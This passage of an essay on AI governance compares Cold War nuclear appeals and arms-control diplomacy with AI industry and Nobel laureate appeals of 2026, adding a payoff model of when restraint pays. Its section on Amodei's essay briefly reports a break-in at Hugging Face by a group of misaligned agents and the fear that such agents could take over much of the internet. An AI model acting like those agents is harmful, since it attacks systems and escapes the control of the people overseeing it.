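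### Leaving it to ordinary institutions

Horowitz and Kahn think all of this starts from the wrong model. In their AI Frontiers essay, they point out that institutions already govern nearly every area where people might use AI, from bank loans to weapons testing, and could adapt to AI one area at a time. They suggest learning from bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization, and from the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) likewise reported that the search for a single global AI institution had faded and that many people expected several overlapping ones instead.

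This approach has the advantage that it doesn't require anyone to forecast the economy of 2040 and can start without an agreement between the United States and China. If AI's benefits spread gradually and no country gains a decisive lead, national taxes and welfare systems could distribute much of the gains, as they did with earlier technologies.

Ordinary institutions are much worse at sharing gains between countries. In 1970 the UN General Assembly set rich countries a target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in aid, and in 2024 they gave about half of that on average. The 1982 Law of the Sea convention promised poorer countries a share of the proceeds of future deep-sea mining and compulsory transfers of mining technology. Rich countries objected, negotiators dropped the compulsory transfers before the convention took effect, and the United States has never joined. It is also unclear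 how a sector-by-sector approach would deal with a country about to dominate every sector at once.

Each of the two approaches can handle part of the problem. Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies, with no global regulator. Alexander expects each country to give its AI systems its own values or leave the choice to companies and individuals. The United States and China would still disagree about how people should live, as nuclear rivals did. They would need to agree on how strong each could become, and on sharing enough with other countries to keep them from undermining the deal. This requires much less agreement than a common idea of a good society would, but they would have to keep renegotiating the terms as their economies grew.

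## The cooperative spirit each case needs

Like nuclear rivals, governments that have to keep renegotiating an AI settlement will need some willingness to deal with one another, whatever the treaty says. Several appeals issued between 1955 and 1985 were attempts to define the attitudes that would let enemies avoid nuclear war while remaining enemies. In 2026, AI researchers, company heads and Nobel laureates issued their own appeals, one of which ends with a line from 1955.

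### What the nuclear appeals asked of enemies

On 9 July 1955 Bertrand Russell presented a manifesto to the press in London. Albert Einstein had signed it a few days before he died that April, and nine other scientists had signed too. Russell wanted names from both sides of the Cold War, so they included Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French physicist and Communist. The manifesto asked readers to think of themselves as members of a species whose survival was in doubt, and to stop asking how their own side could win. Without asking anyone to change their mind about communism, it urged governments to acknowledge publicly that a world war could not further their aims.

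The signers also wanted scientists to meet. In July 1957, a group of 22 scientists met in the Canadian village of Pugwash, including three from the Soviet Union and one from China. The Pugwash conferences have continued since. Participants speak for themselves and in private, so a Soviet physicist could explore an idea without committing the Soviet government to it.

In 1982 a commission led by Olof Palme, a former Swedish prime minister, called for "common security". Its members included Cyrus Vance, who had been President Carter's secretary of state, and Georgy Arbatov, a Soviet adviser on American affairs. The commission argued that a country could not make itself safe at its enemy's expense, because a frightened enemy builds more weapons and keeps them readier to fire. Each side therefore had to count the other's security as part of its own. The commission's proposals included removing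 short-range nuclear weapons from central Europe within about 150 kilometres of either side of the border between the blocs, so that commanders in a border clash would not have to choose between firing them and losing them.

When Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Geneva in November 1985, they issued a joint statement containing the sentence about nuclear war that three presidents repeated in Shenzhen in 2026. They also promised not to seek military superiority, and acknowledged that their systems differed and that serious disagreements remained. Reagan had called the Soviet Union an evil empire two years earlier, and he still expected communism to lose. He and Gorbachev gave up only the idea that either side could win by nuclear war.

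### Whether the appeals changed policy

The political scientist Emanuel Adler argued in 1992 that a small community of American scientists and strategists had worked out the idea of arms control and passed it on to Soviet colleagues, partly through Pugwash. In the best-known example, two American scientists told a Pugwash meeting in India in 1964 that missile defences would only make both sides build more missiles. The Soviet participants disagreed, and in 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still thought it absurd to object to defence. In 1972 the two governments signed a treaty that limited each to two defended sites.

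Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) credits networks of scientists and doctors with influencing Soviet policy on nuclear tests, missile defence and troop numbers. In 1986, for example, the Soviet Academy of Sciences let American seismologists set up instruments near the main Soviet test site. Evangelista explains that such influence was uneven because outsiders found it hard to reach the top of the Soviet state, but hardly anyone could block an idea once it got there.

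Realists explain Soviet cooperation by power and interest instead. The US Senate had approved a missile defence system in 1969, so Moscow had good reason to limit a competition it might lose. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued in 2000 that Gorbachev retreated from the Cold War because the stagnant Soviet economy could no longer support it. Sceptical historians add that Soviet scientists needed the Communist Party's permission to attend Pugwash, and that much of the evidence for Pugwash's influence comes from participants' recollections.

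Economic decline explains why a Soviet leader would want cheaper security, but it doesn't fully explain why Gorbachev sought it through inspections and troop cuts. His predecessors had faced much of the same decline and kept building missiles. Arbatov and the Pugwash scientists had an alternative ready, and in 1986 Gorbachev told his party's congress that security could only be mutual. The appeals probably mattered mainly by supplying worked-out ideas to a leader who already had reasons to want them. Until then they achieved much less. In the 30 years between the manifesto and the Geneva statement, the world's warheads increased from fewer than 3,000 to more than 60,000.

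### The appeals of 2026

Pugwash helped to organise the manifesto's most direct successor. According to Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026), laureates met nuclear specialists, religious leaders and AI workers at a papal estate outside Rome from 14 to 16 July. They adopted the Rome Declaration, published as the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026). It calls for arrangements to share AI's benefits, and for verification that would make a coordinated slowdown possible. Under the declaration, nobody should start fully automated self-improvement of AI systems without the means to monitor and halt it. The laureates also want an agreed timetable for eliminating nuclear weapons. Clarke's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026) emphasises their call for a treaty against the "reckless integration"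 of AI into nuclear operations. The laureates reject the belief that lasting security can rest on fear, although fear drove much of the cooperation on nuclear weapons.

On 28 July, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its 1,171 signers include Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research, because no company or country wants to slow down alone. It doesn't yet ask anyone to slow down. One signer, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Russell had a similar purpose when he asked governments for a public acknowledgement.

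In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for going more slowly. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the break-in at Hugging Face had shown what a large group of misaligned agents could do. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over much of the internet. The essay proposed three steps:

1. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
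2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed the call the same day (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). On 30 November, Amodei proposed turning these ideas into law, including speed limits on AI systems that build their successors (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Also on 30 November, OpenAI argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people (*People must remain in control of the future*). Those limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on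 Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control. But the 11 weeks after Amodei's first essay produced a voluntary accord at the White House and no new laws (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

### Regulatory capture and racing while warning

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Sacks argued that large companies could absorb the fixed costs of audits, while businesses with many small, specialised models could not. The media scholar Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also thinks the proposals serve Anthropic, but wants the government to do more. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere, but thinks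 that evaluators who work at Anthropic's offices, for perhaps a fifth of what its employees earn, would soon want jobs there. He expects them to resemble Enron's auditors more than bank supervisors, who have legal authority.

In his November essay, Amodei asks for legal requirements, which partly answers Karpf. Sacks's objection is a reason to exempt small developers, though some small models are dangerous too. A rule isn't wrong just because it would help Anthropic, but that benefit is a good reason for someone else to write it.

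*The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on 18 November, makes a different charge, that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI "yet races to build it first". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, note that the company went public the next day and raised more than $81 billion. The signers agree on little besides Anthropic, since they include Nate Soares, who wants to stop the race, and Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster progress.

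In his defence, Amodei argues that a leading company can pull its rivals towards safer practices because recruits and customers reward those practices. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Joseph Rotblat, who signed the 1955 manifesto and helped found Pugwash, had made the opposite choice in 1944, when he left the American bomb project after learning that Germany was not close to a bomb. His departure didn't slow the project, which supports Amodei's view that abstaining achieves little. But it meant that nobody could accuse Rotblat of selling what he warned against. The AI companies are open to that accusation, and Curi (2026) reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* that AI leaders are becoming a political liability in Washington.

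### What both cases require

The nuclear record suggests four attitudes that rivals need in order to show restraint, and advanced AI seems to require three more.

| Attitude | Nuclear example | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of common fate | The 1955 manifesto | Common to all the appeals |
| Attention to the rival's fears | Common security | Rare |
| Restraint without friendship | The Geneva statement | Altman and Musk, on paper |
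| Willingness to be inspected | Inspectors at missile factories | Outside evaluators, but none from a rival country |
| Giving up real benefits | Hardly needed | A few delayed models |
| Accepting the rival's share | Equal limits on weapons | Benefit-sharing in the Rome Declaration |
| Tolerating different ideals | Each side kept its own system | Mostly undiscussed |

A sense of common fate is the easiest of these to express, but it isn't enough. American and Soviet leaders knew in the early 1980s that a nuclear war would ruin both countries, yet relations were terrible. Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he was surprised to learn how many Soviet leaders were genuinely afraid of America. He had assumed they knew the United States would never attack first. Someone who assumes this reads a rival's defensive preparations as aggression.

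The AI appeals contain little about a rival's fears. Amodei says that pacing could give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", and wants to keep export controls on chips. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. China might well respond as the Soviet Union did to the American nuclear monopoly in 1945.

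Altman and Musk have been fighting in court since 2024, so their support for the same essay is some evidence that AI rivals can agree without liking each other. But signing a statement is much easier than accepting inspection. Under the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years, and Soviet inspectors lived outside one in Utah. Anthropic's evaluators are a step toward this kind of inspection, but Chinese engineers would have more reason to trust an inspection they had helped carry out.

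### What AI adds

Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and slowing AI could mean more deaths like his. The appeals mostly avoid this subject by saying that progress will still feel fast. That may be true if the delay lasts weeks or months, but it is harder to believe for the year or two Amodei hopes to gain before AI reaches critical capability levels.

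A rival's share is also harder to accept with AI than with nuclear weapons. Each superpower gave up very little by accepting equal numbers of warheads, because extra warheads were of little use. A larger Chinese share of the world's AI would mean more Chinese wealth and influence every year, even if both countries kept the peace. The Rome Declaration mentions benefit-sharing but not who should give up what, which is what most of the argument would be about.

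It closes by quoting Russell and Einstein's advice to "remember your humanity, and forget the rest". That was excellent advice about nuclear war, but with advanced AI people would have to settle some of the questions it sets aside, such as how much authority AI systems should have and how to support people whose work nobody needed. Most people would probably accept the principle that people should always remain in control, but even that principle is not neutral, because it conflicts with the view that some AI systems may one day deserve rights.

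Tolerance would be enough wherever countries could give different answers at home, but it would be harder than in the Cold War if each side expected the other's answers to spread with its technology or become permanent.

### Interests and goodwill

A realist may reply that goodwill and manifestos make no difference, because whether the two sides practise restraint depends only on whether it serves them both. The blog Continuations argues for slowing down on the basis of interests alone. It says that customers will need years to absorb what current models can do, while spending on data centres keeps growing, so every company would be better off if all of them slowed down together. AI Impacts, a research group, asks why Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei don't just agree to pause if they are all so worried.

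One reason is that competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to restrict what they make. Amodei says that some forms of coordination would need government support. Each company also has to wonder whether the others would keep the agreement, and whether a company outside it would overtake them all.

Attitudes can also change what is in a country's interest. In the race described earlier, two countries get 3 each if both hold back. If only one races, it gets r and its rival gets 0. Suppose each country adds w times its rival's payoff to its own, where w is positive for goodwill and negative for ill will. When the rival holds back, holding back is worth 3 + 3w and racing is worth r, so holding back is in a country's interest if w is at least (r − 3)/3. If a country that holds back also loses c in delayed benefits, w must be at least (r + c − 3)/3.

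If a nuclear attack would do equal damage D to both sides, attacking is worth −D − wD to a government and refraining is worth 0. Attacking is the better choice only if w is below −1, meaning that the government cares more about ruining its rival than about saving itself. The table compares the cases, assuming that the rival refrains.

| Case | Lowest w at which restraint pays |
|---|---|
| Nuclear attack that would destroy both sides | −1 |
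| AI race, winner likely to lose control (r = 2) | −0.33 |
| The same race, if holding back loses 1.5 | 0.17 |
| AI race, winner likely to keep control (r = 4) | 0.33 |
| The same race, if holding back loses 1.5 | 0.83 |

The payoffs are invented, but the order of the cases is informative. Nuclear peace can survive almost any amount of hatred, while restraint over AI can survive some hostility only if leaders fear losing control and give up little by waiting. Otherwise restraint needs goodwill, and a w of 0.83 is more than most governments feel even towards their allies.

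So the realist is mostly right about nuclear war, and less so about AI. Penalties for cheating lower r, and benefit-sharing lowers c, so a good agreement can replace much of the goodwill. But somebody has to negotiate the agreement first, while r and c are still high. The realist's best advice for that stage is to rely on sacrifices more than declarations, because a government or company that doesn't mean what it says will be reluctant to sacrifice anything to back it up.

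By that standard, the AI appeals have involved fairly little sacrifice. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic postponed training its next model by six weeks and pushed back some releases. That is a real sacrifice when rivals are close behind, though small beside the $81 billion the company raised. In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests for about a year and a half, while the United States carried out more than 20 of its own. Even so, American officials at first called it propaganda, partly because the Soviet Union had just finished a busy series of tests.

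### Whose unity?

Appeals to common humanity can also serve the side that issues them. The British historian E. H. Carr argued in 1939 that calls for international solidarity tend to come from powers strong enough to run the united world they describe. Weaker powers can use them too. In 1950 the Stockholm Appeal, sponsored by the Soviet bloc, collected hundreds of millions of signatures for an unconditional ban on atomic weapons. Many signers were sincere, but a ban without inspection would have strongly favored the Soviet Union, which had about five atomic weapons while the United States had about 300.

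Both leading AI powers now call for cooperation on terms that suit them. Amodei wants democracies to coordinate first, keep their lead, and then approach China. China has proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, headquartered in Shanghai. Each side can honestly believe its plan is good for everyone, which makes its own bias harder to notice.

If Beijing offered a slowdown that preserved a Chinese lead and kept American companies short of chips, Washington would refuse, so it shouldn't expect Beijing to accept the reverse out of a sense of common fate. Amodei would reply that democratic and authoritarian governments are not interchangeable, and that it matters a great deal which of them controls the most powerful systems. Many people outside China would agree. But this is an argument for winning, and a government that relies on it should offer its rival terms based on the rival's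 interests, without claiming to speak for humanity.

It also helps if both sides write the appeal. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) names only American or American-owned companies. The signers of the 1955 manifesto had opposed loyalties, and its footnotes record some of their disagreements. Where the text called for limits on national sovereignty, Joliot-Curie, who had also led the campaign behind the Stockholm Appeal, added that everyone would have to agree to the limits and that they should be in everyone's interest. Hermann Muller, an American geneticist, wanted any reduction in arms to be balanced. An AI appeal with footnotes from American and Chinese signers would be less stirring than those published so far, but each government would find it harder to dismiss as the other's plan.
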